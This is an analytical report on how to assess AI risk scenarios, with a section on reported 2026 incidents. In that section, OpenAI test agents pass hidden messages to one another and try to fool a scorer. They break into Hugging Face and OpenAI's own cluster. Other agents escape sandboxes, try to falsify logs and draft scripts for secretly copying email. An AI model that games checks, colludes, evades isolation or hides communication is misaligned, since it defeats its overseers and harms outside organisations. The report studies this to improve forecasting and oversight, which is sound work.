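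A scenario that passes is stable, meaning that nothing in the table pushes it to change. It may still be unlikely, because the world may never reach it. Weimer-Jehle also counts how many starting combinations lead to each consistent scenario, but this count isn't a probability, because it gives every starting combination equal weight and can change with the rule for updating them.

Stability could be the wrong thing to look for in a disaster scenario. A utility with no staff who can take over might hire some after its first long blackout, which would make the arrangement in the grid story temporary. If experts rated the pressure to hire as strong, the method would reject the combination of a long blackout and no staff, even though the story needs it to last only nine days. Analysts could keep the rejected combinations that occur on the way to a stable one and check them for danger.

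### Detail makes a story convincing

A bigger problem is that readers take coherence as a sign that a story is likely. Adding an event to a story can't make the story more likely. Whenever A and B both happen, B happens, so A and B together can't be more likely than B. People who judge the combination more likely than B commit the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether forecasters would rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone. In July 1982, they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that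 year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

Students made the same mistake when estimating the chance of a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people. They gave a 2.2% chance to such a flood somewhere in North America and a 3.1% chance to one caused by an earthquake in California.

The connection between the events seems to matter a great deal. Tversky and Kahneman told students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. About 58% chose the second. When the question paired Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated Mr G. instead, only 29% did. In other problems, adding a cause or motive raised people's estimates most when it explained the event well, seemed fairly likely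 on its own and wouldn't have occurred to them otherwise, which is the kind of cause scenario writers look for.

The Istanbul result has a more charitable explanation. The forecasters who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others hadn't considered. If so, their higher estimate could be reasonable, and the other group's was too low. No forecaster contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. But this explanation can't explain the answers about Mr F., because those students saw both statements side by side.

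Some of those students may have read "a heart attack" as "a heart attack, but not over 55". The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that using separate groups rules out that kind of misreading in the diplomatic case. Each design largely makes up for the other's weaknesses, so it is hard to dismiss both results.

Tversky and Kahneman compare the scenario writer to a lawyer who fills in unknown facts, such as a motive. These additions make the case more coherent and persuasive, though each one can only lower its probability.

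### Multiplying the steps

To see how much probability detail can cost, divide the grid story into five steps:

1. Utilities let AI agents run their grids.
2. Engineers stop checking the agents' decisions.
3. In a heatwave, the agents cut off districts whose meters don't report outages.
4. Nobody is left who can take over.
5. The outages last nine days.

Suppose each of the five steps has a probability of 0.8 given that the earlier ones have happened, which is a very generous assumption. The probability of all five is then 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, so the story probably won't happen, even though each step is likely given the ones before it.

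Adding the hospitals that move their patients, with a probability of 0.9 given everything before, lowers the total to 0.29. The story reads better with the hospitals because they show how the outages affect people, and a judge using the criteria of Wicke and colleagues would also give credit for a second-order effect. A writer can't completely avoid this trade-off between detail and probability. Without the silent meters, the story would be more likely, but engineers would have nothing specific to check.

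Some details lower a story's probability much less than others. If the meters send no data and the engineers' screens show only meter data, then the screens show no outage, so adding that sentence doesn't make the story any less likely. Specifying "nine days" lowers the probability a lot, because eight or ten would make the story false. "More than a week" would be just as useful to most readers.

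### When multiplication gives too low a number

Multiplying the probabilities of steps can also mislead forecasters. Almost any event looks improbable if they divide it into enough steps and give each a modest probability. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy, and it usually involves two mistakes.

One mistake is to set the conditional probabilities too low. People tend to judge a later step by today's conditions, when they should assume that the earlier steps have already happened. It may seem unlikely now that a utility would let all its experienced operators go, but it is much less surprising at a utility that has already handed its grid to AI agents and stopped checking their decisions. If an analyst gives each of the five steps 0.6 when the right figure is 0.8, the estimate for the whole scenario is 0.08 instead of 0.33, about four times too low.

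The other mistake is to leave out different routes to the same outcome. A city on an AI-run grid could lose power for over a week because of a storm, a faulty software update or an attack. Suppose that, if the grid story doesn't happen, there is a 30% chance of such a blackout by another route. The probability of the outcome is then 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.3 ≈ 0.53, so the blackout is slightly more likely than not even though the grid story has only a 33% chance of happening.

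Tversky and Kahneman also warn that when people judge probability by imagining scenarios, they tend to rate an outcome that comes from one series of likely steps above an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. Loss of control is probably closer to the second kind, because safeguards can fail in many ways and each story about a failure looks far-fetched.

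Neither mistake makes it wrong to multiply the probabilities. If the conditional probabilities are correct, the five-step story has a probability of 0.33, and other routes to the outcome don't raise it. Someone who defends the story by pointing to storms and software updates is defending the outcome, not the story. The correction can also go too far. A fluent explanation of why the staff left may lead a reader to give that step a probability of 0.95 without any evidence about utilities.

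A forecaster often doesn't need all five numbers, because a story can't be more likely than its least likely step. If there is a 2% chance that a grid operator would rely on meters alone, the story has at most a 2% chance of happening, however well the rest fits. That limit applies only to this story. Long blackouts on AI-run grids could happen in other ways, so the forecaster still needs to estimate their probability separately.

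### Ruling scenarios out

A scenario that contradicts itself has a probability of zero. The version of the grid story in which nobody can take over and yet the night shift does is an example, and no evidence about utilities could make it more likely. The author may be able to remove the contradiction, but the result is a different scenario that needs its own assessment.

A lack of contradictions is much weaker evidence. At most one of the 64 combinations left in the AI case can occur, so their average probability is at most 1.6%. All 64 are consistent, so consistency alone cannot make a scenario likely.

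A scenario can have a high consistency score and still be unlikely. *Quality Key Figures for Developing Future Scenarios* recommends the scenarios with the highest total consistency, but the technique behind it deliberately leaves out probabilities. A total can also hide a conflict. Four factors make six pairs, and a scenario with five pairs rated +2 and one rated −3 scores 7, while one with all six rated +1 scores only 6. A team that uses totals should therefore discard scenarios with an impossible pair before ranking the rest, and should treat the ranking as a measure of how well the factors fit together. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods to its finished scenarios but decided against it, so forecasters who want to use them need to get probabilities elsewhere.

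## Transparency and what an outsider can check

Anyone can look for contradictions in a scenario by reading it. But readers need more information to learn why the author chose a heatwave over a storm, or who told the author about the meters, and many scenarios leave it out. Most people would call a scenario transparent if it included that information, though some researchers use the word to mean something quite different.

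### Two meanings of one word

Wicke and colleagues use "transparency" as another name for order effects, the further consequences of a scenario's outcomes. They rate a scenario high if it gives the potential effects of all its outcomes, medium if it gives the effects of only some, and low if it gives none. In the refugee experiment, 62% of the scenarios rated high and 3% low.

The grid story rates high because it describes only one outcome and includes an effect of it, hospitals moving patients. If an editor added that two substations burned out but gave no effect of that, the rating would drop to medium, even though readers would know more.

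A high rating doesn't mean that the author explained the reasoning. Of the 176 forecasts in the students' first scenarios, 61% gave an outcome without a cause, and the rest gave only one cause. The students were better at describing what would follow from an event than at explaining why they expected it, though nobody had asked them for forecasts or reasons.

The more familiar meaning is traceability, which is whether a reader can follow how the authors arrived at the scenario. Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, breaks it down into four questions:

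1. Which future developments did the authors consider?
2. How did they think these developments would affect one another?
3. How did they put each scenario together?
4. Why did they choose this set of scenarios and not a larger, smaller or different one?

Transparency matters most to people who weren't involved in the work. Citing earlier research, Kosow says that their only alternative to taking part is a full account of the reasoning. The account has to include the weak points and the disagreements, which may be why researchers often recommend such accounts but rarely produce them. Traceability also depends on the reader, since a minister who receives the summary may be unable to trace a scenario that is easy to trace for a specialist who helped write it.

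### Two projects that tried

Kosow studied two projects that combined cross-impact balance with computer simulation. One prepared data for environmental models of Germany in 2030. The other wrote scenarios of water management in Lima in 2040. She observed the work, read the documents, drew on 32 interviews, and scored traceability from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high).

| What a reader might want to trace | Germany | Lima |
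|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about future developments | 5 | 5 |
| Assumptions about how they affect one another | 2 for outsiders and non-experts, 6 for the project's own method experts | The same |
| How each scenario was put together | 3 for outsiders and non-experts, 6 for the project's own method experts | The same |
| Why the project chose this set | 3, for experts only | 1, for the project's experts only |

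The formal method recorded the reasoning, but mainly for people who understood the method. Even members of the groups that worked on the scenarios understood it only roughly. When the teams turned the results into stories and numbers, the links between factors were hidden again. It was hard for almost anyone to trace how the set of scenarios was chosen, and an outsider needs to know this to judge whether the set leaves out something important.

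Kosow also scored consistency at four levels: within a scenario, between the scenarios in a set, between a scenario's different forms (such as a story and a table of figures), and between the models behind those forms. Germany scored 6 on each of the first two levels. Lima scored lower, with 5 and 4, because its team dropped the method's structure in one of its four scenarios to keep the group's support.

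Lima's stories and figures matched fairly well on the surface (4), but the models behind them did not (2). An outsider with only the finished scenarios would have missed that mismatch. Kosow notes that people can compare underlying models only if they can trace what those models assume.

Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct the missing reasoning. Kosow describes how Schweizer and Kriegler did this for a set of emissions scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They worked out what the stories assumed about the links between factors, then used cross-impact balance to test whether the combinations were consistent. The stories varied widely in consistency, and the set left out several fully consistent scenarios.

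Kosow's scores are her own assessments of only two projects, although two informants checked each case report. She also found that most of her interviewees gave little thought to traceability or consistency. If that is typical, authors probably won't document their reasoning unless a funder or publisher requires it.

### Passing one test and failing the other

The grid story rates high on order effects but does badly on Kosow's questions. Readers can see that the developers chose reported outages as the target, but not which other targets the author considered. Some of the links are clear from the wording, but the author doesn't explain why the story combines a heatwave with missing staff, or why there is only one scenario.

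Suppose the author deletes the sentence about hospitals and adds this note, which is as invented as the story:

> Two metering engineers told me that some older meters send nothing during a power cut. A third doubted that any utility would rely on them. I considered including a storm but decided against it, because storms also bring down lines and would hide the agents' part in the outages. I assume that no rule will set a minimum number of control-room staff. If regulators introduce one, the scenario no longer works.

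The story now rates low on order effects because it doesn't describe any effects of the outages. But a reader can ask other engineers about the meters, argue about the storm and watch for the staffing rule. A forecaster would learn much more from the note than from the hospitals, though an emergency planner might prefer the hospitals.

### What a traceable AI scenario would publish

The note contains, on a small scale, what an outsider needs to check a scenario about AI: the sources, the experts consulted, the options rejected, the assumptions, and signs that would show the scenario is wrong. The method the Centre for Future Generations published for its five scenarios about advanced AI is unusually detailed and does well on most of this list.

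The Centre names the sources for its figures and four earlier scenario projects that it learned from. It also defines its assumptions precisely enough that people can dispute them. For example, it defines large-scale misuse as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or a change of more than 3% in election outcomes.

The Centre says it lists all 20 participating experts, but the list has 18 names, three of them the Centre's own senior fellows. The names are still useful because they let readers see which experts also write AI scenarios. Readers mostly can't see what each expert said or which objections the team rejected.

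The Centre explains why it rejected each of the 13 unused parameters in its tables and why it excluded four groups of combinations. It reveals much less about how it sorted the remaining combinations into ten narratives. It describes the considerations and gives one example, but doesn't list the narratives. Kosow found the same weakness in both of her projects.

The Centre doesn't say what evidence would show a scenario to be wrong. Its yearly projections include scores on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks on which 0 stands for the starting solution and 1 for a strong reference solution. The fastest scenario has a score of 1.21 for the end of 2025. But the Centre calls these scores demonstrative, not predictions, so a miss wouldn't count against the scenario. It would have been more useful to name a few results that would lead the Centre to withdraw or rewrite a scenario.

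The same figures show why publishing the working is worthwhile. The Centre starts from a score of 0.75 in 2024 and describes steady gains of 0.2 to 0.25 points a year through 2028 in this scenario. That would give at most 1.00 for 2025, not 1.21, unless the first year was an exception. Readers can notice this only because the Centre published its working. A project that published only its stories would have fewer visible errors, so a judge who only counts those errors will favour projects that disclose less.

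The Centre describes its account as a "transparent record" of how it combined foresight tools with judgement. It doesn't claim that others could repeat its method and get the same scenarios. Transparency seems the right standard, since two teams could document every decision and still make different ones.

### Whether judges agree

Two outsiders with the same documents may still reach different verdicts. Wicke and colleagues checked their coding for consistency by having it repeated. Such a retest can show that a coder applies a rule the same way twice, but another person might apply it differently.

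Curnin and colleagues tested agreement between raters before using their Scenario Quality Assessment Method on a collection of material about crisis management. The method's criteria come from the literature on futures and foresight. They presumably measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, since they cite a guide to it. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the scenarios rather than from differences between raters or chance.

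Raters may find it hard to agree on creativity, which the method includes, because their judgments depend on what they have seen before. The silent meters could seem highly original to an official but familiar to a metering engineer.

The percentage of scenarios on which two judges agree can be misleading. In the refugee experiment, 98.5% of the scenarios were rated high on coherence and the rest medium. If two judges rated scenarios at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.985² + 0.015² ≈ 97% of them. For order effects, where 62% were rated high, 35% medium and 3% low, random judges would agree on only about 51%. Agreement of 97% would be excellent for order effects but no better than chance for coherence.

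Even when judges really agree, their verdict can be wrong. They could all apply the rule about clear links to the telephone-line story and give it the top rating for plausibility. Traceability is still useful because it helps judges find out what they disagree about. For instance, Uuk and colleagues published their rules for combining studies of loss of control, so a critic who rejects one rating can work out whether the grade would change.

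### Details that could help an attacker

Publishing every detail of a misuse scenario could be harmful. An account of how a gang breaks into a hospital's network is easiest to check if it names the weakness, the tools and the order of the steps, but those details would also help another gang. The risk is greater for biological weapons, where one successful imitator could do enormous damage. Loss-of-control scenarios carry less of this risk, though a saboteur could learn something from the silent meters too.

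Authors can say what the attacker achieves at each stage without saying how. For example, they can publish "The gang gets into the network in 20% of its attempts." Readers can then check the arithmetic and the order of the stages, and compare the 20% with records of past attacks, but they have to take the AI system's contribution on trust. Authors can also withhold the details until defenders have fixed the weakness, which works for a software fault but less well for a danger that nobody knows how to remove.

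A third compromise is to give the full version to a few expert reviewers and publish their names and conclusions. The scenario then becomes traceable, in Kosow's terms, only to those reviewers. How useful this is depends on who chooses them and whether the reviewers can publish an unfavourable opinion.

Withholding details also protects weak work, because readers can't tell a step that the author removed for safety from one that the author never worked out. The author should mark each gap and give the reason for it, and a reviewer should confirm that the withheld material exists. Otherwise, a judge who rates the public version for completeness or plausibility would either penalise careful authors or give careless ones the benefit of the doubt.

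### Exercises behind closed doors

Some of the people who know the most about AI systems don't publish their scenarios. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios on 9 October 2026 that AI companies are privately preparing for the aftermath of a disaster. According to the text reposted in Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. The cause could be misuse or a swarm of AI agents that escapes from a company's internal tests.

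The exercises are mainly about what happens next in politics. The planners assume that Democrats will try to shut down AI quickly and run into trouble. Much of the work is about educating members of Congress. The companies also want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster.

OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios that are "not treated as inevitable" and "help us prepare for a variety of circumstances". This explains why OpenAI holds the exercises but not why it keeps them private. Anthropic declined to comment. The existence of such exercises wasn't a secret, since the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) lists "incident readiness exercises" as part of Anthropic's policy at the time.

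Companies could have legitimate reasons to keep their exercises secret. A realistic exercise might expose weaknesses in their security, and employees may speak more freely if nobody will quote them. A company might also want to hide a plan for influencing legislation. Outsiders can't tell which of these reasons applies, if any.

Outsiders can't be sure what the scenarios are about. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, which relies on the Axios report, emphasizes a rogue AI attacking infrastructure more than the political aftermath. Axios also reported that many industry insiders expect a major event within six to twelve months. A forecaster would want to know whether that expectation comes from detailed scenarios with evidence for each step or from general alarm, because the two deserve very different weight.

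Scenarios that follow a disaster to its political consequences could easily rate high for "transparency" on Wicke and colleagues' scale, even though nobody outside the companies can read them. The companies could allow some checking without publishing the scenarios. They could disclose what kinds of events they rehearsed, who took part and what they changed afterwards, and let an independent observer attend.

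## What history can tell, and how earlier scenarios have fared

Companies that rehearse for an AI disaster have no earlier one to base the exercise on. Forecasters normally start from how often something has happened before, but nobody has yet irrecoverably lost control of an AI system. There has also been little time for it to happen, because agents that can break into a company's servers without help are very new.

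### What a quiet record can show

A record with no events still limits how frequent the events can be. If they occur at random at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), as in the calculation for unlisted events. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a record this quiet would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3/T

After three quiet years, this 95% upper bound is one event a year. Lowering it to one event in a hundred years would take 300 quiet years. Unlike that earlier calculation, the bound needs no starting guess, but it isn't an estimate of the true rate, because we would also expect three quiet years if that rate were one event in a million years.

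The formula assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful for AI because developers replace their models so often. If only the last six months are relevant, the bound rises to six events a year. The record also can't be used to estimate the rate of human extinction, because anyone who looks at it will find no extinctions, whatever the rate was.

### Borrowing a record from another technology

One substitute is a reference class from an older technology. Commercial nuclear power has accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five reactors melted down in its three best-known accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years. Another possible class is software that spreads beyond its author's control, such as the Morris worm, a student's self-copying program that disabled thousands of computers in 1988. Many programs have spread this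 way since.

Loss of control looks very rare if the reference class is nuclear reactors and routine if it is computer worms. AI agents resemble reactors in that trained staff watch over them, and worms in that they are easily copied software. A forecaster could use both classes, but the resulting range would be too wide to help much. The AI equivalent of a reactor-year is also unclear. In one set of tests in July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which could count as one system or as tens of thousands.

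A scenario can help with the choice because it breaks the event into steps, some of which have better records than the event as a whole. For the grid story, a forecaster could look up how often control-room staff fail to take over from automatic systems in time. The forecaster would still have no record of agents cutting off districts to improve a statistic.

### Asking 272 experts

Another substitute is to ask experts. In the Delphi method, they give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used this method with 272 experts from companies, universities, national governments and AI safety institutes.

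The experts spread their probability for each of 24 risks over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for 2025 to 2030. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments add no new AI-specific measures ("business as usual"), and once assuming that they make practical, cost-effective efforts. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms.

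Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. With practical measures, the average probability stayed above 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for five, including dangerous capabilities and weapons and cyberattacks.

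These numbers are hard to use as base rates. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%. But the risks overlap, since a cyberattack may depend on a dangerous capability, so the combined figure the experts had in mind could be much lower. We can't calculate how much lower from the survey's averages. A few very high answers can also pull an average up, and people in the fault-tree experiment gave a cause more weight when researchers split it in two, which could matter with 24 separate headings.

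A single large hurricane can pass the $100 billion threshold, so "catastrophic" here covers much more than irrecoverable loss of control. The experts also rated broad headings, so two who gave "dangerous capabilities" the same probability may have imagined quite different events, such as someone stealing a model and a model escaping. Their answers seem more useful for comparing risks than for estimating the probability of any one scenario.

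### The incidents of 2026

The sparse historical record gained a case in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string called a flag.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to training runs in May. Agents in those runs used Artifactory, a service they needed for installing software, to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Heavy use by the agents brought the service down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and resumed testing. By 8 July, agents had found a way to leave messages again, this time in directory names.

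METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the following days. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and its investigators worked with one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. They also found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

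Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had obtained the flags, but some agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would, so they looked for ways to fool it.

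On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face passwords or similar credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents used two previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by 12 July they had broad access to several groups of them. Other agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI began stopping the test runs after a security alert on 19 July.

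Investigators disagree somewhat about why the agents hacked Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for reference solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, but its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, although METR reported that, apart from the omissions it noted, this removed nothing important to its conclusions. Since even people with the logs don't fully agree on a cause, forecasters should be careful about drawing lessons from the case.

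Other incidents followed or came to light:

- Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September in which its models had internet access by mistake during tests, as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* recounts. One model mistook a real business for its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Another uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed.
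- On 20 October, about 40 agents that the research company Trajectory Labs had given an impossible task probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. The agents had instructions never to give up. In the account of the incident in AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), some recognised a local copy of the site as a substitute and found their way back to the real one.
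- Also in October, an agent took customer records from WorkOS, a software company. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) relays the company's explanation that a researcher was testing the agent and never meant it to touch WorkOS.
- On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts for secretly copying outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them.

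The public list is probably far from complete. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing" (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI had made only 27 cases public. No court has tested these claims, and IBTimes UK points out that losing control of an agent is not the same as a successful attack.

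### Why these cases are precursors

The 2026 incidents don't meet the strict definition of loss of control, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI stopped the runs and locked away the model mainly responsible. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests. The published accounts don't suggest damage close to $1.4 billion, the threshold Stix and colleagues use to separate a deviation from bounded loss of control.

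Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, nevertheless calls them "significant loss of control events", which fits the looser sense of the term. Stix and colleagues had warned in 2025 that the lack of an agreed definition could lead people to raise false alarms over lesser events and to miss early warning signs. Both seem to be real risks here, because people could count the Hugging Face incident as the disaster itself and conclude that such disasters are survivable, or dismiss it because everyone recovered and learn nothing from it.

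Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, goes furthest in the other direction. She helped investigate the incident and writes in a personal capacity that it feels more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within about six months agents will be able to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company, and thinks such a deployment could draw in newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until it controlled the company. Her observations of the agents are strong evidence for the first steps of this scenario. The later steps are still hypothetical, because these agents made little effort to hide from people and had no long-term plan to stay.

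As near misses, the incidents are more useful for testing the steps of a scenario than for estimating how often the worst outcome happens. Suppose there were 80 losses of control and none was irrecoverable. The rule of three works for trials as well as for years, so the chance that any one of them becomes irrecoverable has an upper bound of about 3/80, or just under 4%. With the 27 public cases, the bound would be 11%. But multiplying either bound by its number of cases gives three disasters over the period, the same upper limit that the record without disasters gave before anyone counted near misses. To lower that limit, a forecaster needs separate evidence about how rarely such an event goes further. The 80 cases also weren't independent trials, since agents shared models and even instructions.

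Near misses show which safeguards failed. An internal team at OpenAI saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who led the response in July didn't know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises these missed signs. Scenario writers therefore have good evidence for including a step in which someone notices a problem and doesn't pass it on. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such logs would give forecasters a denominator that doesn't depend on lawsuits.

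Counts of public reports are a poor substitute. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) gives more than 300 incidents for July, nearly double June's total, but these include systems that lied or ignored instructions. The Hugging Face news broke in mid-July and may have prompted more people to report incidents.

### The larger record of misuse

Forecasters of misuse have more past incidents to count than forecasters of loss of control. Criminals used AI before agents could act alone, and their victims often have a reason to report the crime. One entry in the OECD monitor describes fake video calls that thieves used to steal identities and large amounts of cryptocurrency. Bot Mutiny mentions attacks on South Korean banks and intrusions by a China-linked group, both carried out with ARTEX, the hacking framework that the WorkOS researcher was testing.

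Globaia's *Real-world incident record* reports over 14,000 entries in the OECD's AI incident monitor and over 5,000 in the AI Incident Database. These totals cover all kinds of harm, not only misuse, and they grow when journalists pay more attention. The entries still show that fraud with AI is common, and they can help analysts check the steps of a fraud scenario.

The advantage disappears for the worst kinds of misuse. No one has killed large numbers of people with a weapon that AI helped to design, so anyone forecasting that has to rely on 3/T again, despite its problems. Even many cases of voice fraud don't help, because voice fraud doesn't involve the steps that make a biological attack difficult.

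The WorkOS case also shows that the two records can be hard to separate. The company's logs showed an intruder taking customer records in bulk, as a thief would. The case was recognized as an accident only after a researcher came forward and explained what the agent was supposed to be doing. If the researcher had kept quiet, the databases would probably have listed it as misuse.

### Earlier scenarios and the events of July

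The informal comparison below covers two scenarios from before July 2026: *AI 2027* and "Decentralised mayhem", one of the endings by the Centre for Future Generations. The verdicts are this report's own and don't come from the scenarios' authors or any published grading.

| What happened in 2026 | *AI 2027* | "Decentralised mayhem" |
|---|---|---|
| Agents under test broke into outside companies | A model that is good at hacking, but no such break-in | No, criminals are behind the attacks |
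| Hundreds of agents worked together against the rules | Yes, but in late 2027 and with a far more capable model | No |
| The agents were trying to get a passing score | Partly, since a model hides a failure to get better ratings | No |
| Criminals and spies used AI agents for intrusions | The danger appears, mainly as a risk for the future | Yes, with altered open-weight models |

*AI 2027* predicted the mechanisms well. It said that training a model to write code and browse the web would also make it a good hacker, and that developers would be unable to tell whether its honesty was deep or shallow. It did not predict the setting, in which people lost control of a batch of test runs because a fifth of the questions had no known answer. It also placed serious misalignment much later, after AI had taken over most AI research. *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, an outside comparison, similarly concludes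 that alignment problems arrived well before the capabilities that were expected to cause them.

"Decentralised mayhem" has the better account of misuse, but it did not predict July's events. In the scenario, crime leads to laws against publishing large models, whereas California's lawsuit is about how a developer tested a model it never published. The scenario covers later years too, so parts of it could still happen.

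Both scenarios missed details that surprised even an expert. When Cotra began investigating a few weeks after the attack, she already knew that a break-in had happened, but she lists five things she still had wrong: its scale, the amount of messaging, the agents' aim, their willingness to risk their own tasks for the group, and their attempts to falsify logs. A writer in 2025 could hardly have been expected to do better, and a scenario doesn't need to be right about all five to be useful. A developer who took the hacking passage in *AI 2027* seriously would have had a reason to check how isolated its test agents were.

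The table almost certainly makes both scenarios look better than they are, because knowing what happened makes it easy to pick out the passages that fit. Suppose a scenario has ten distinctive features, and each has an independent 30% chance of turning up within a few years, however good the scenario is. On average three will turn up, and the chance that none does is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so nearly every author could point to at least one match. Readers also tend to remember the few scenarios that came close and forget the rest.

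Kokotajlo's 2021 story *What 2026 looks like* may seem more useful in hindsight than it was when it was published. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, says a reader could mistake the older story for a slightly garbled but reasonable history of the years since. That is impressive for a text written before ChatGPT. But a reader who knows the history can recognize and forgive the garbled parts, which a reader in 2021 had no way to identify.

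Graders can limit the problem by stating in advance what evidence would change each verdict. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this in grading a well-known 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rated three predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. Readers can still dispute the choice of predictions, but the grader can't change the criteria later without readers being able to tell.

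### How the authors graded AI 2027

The AI Futures Project also graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's numbers for 2025 with the results and expresses each result as a percentage of the predicted pace. It puts overall progress at about 65% of that pace and judges most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
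|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over competitors | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. The authors averaged over categories because seven of their 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging over the individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. One result also depends heavily on which forecast it is compared with. The length of coding task that models can complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published, which contained an error.

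Their worst result concerns how much AI speeds up research on AI software. In a discussion on the Second Thoughts blog, one of the authors attributes most of the low score to a revised starting point. The authors wrote the scenario before METR published a trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, and they later decided that they had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025. The low score therefore reflects that overestimate as well as errors in the forecast itself.

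Some of the successful qualitative predictions were easy to make, and the authors say this about their description of how companies train models to follow written rules. They also discuss a possible failure, their prediction that ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. xAI's Grok later called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote had excluded incidents that users provoked, and the authors leave open whether that exclusion covers this one.

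The forecasters deserve credit for publishing numbers that could be proved wrong. But a single figure for pace makes sense only if events are following the course the scenario describes. The July attack was ahead of the scenario in one respect, while coding scores had been behind it, and no single multiplier can describe both. The grading also covers only 2025, so it can't be used to judge the parts about loss of control. The forecasters use it to shift their dates. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they get mid-2028 to mid-2030.

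### Whether scenario work improves forecasts

Comparing *AI 2027* with forecasts made without a scenario could help show whether writing the scenario helped. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of such forecasts. Respondents expected the best model to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but it scored 81%, so they were too optimistic about coding, as *AI 2027* was. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two, while *AI 2027* was close on the revenue of one company. The comparison hardly favours either method, because the dates and questions differ, and *AI 2027* had an exceptionally good forecaster among its authors who might have done as well without a story.

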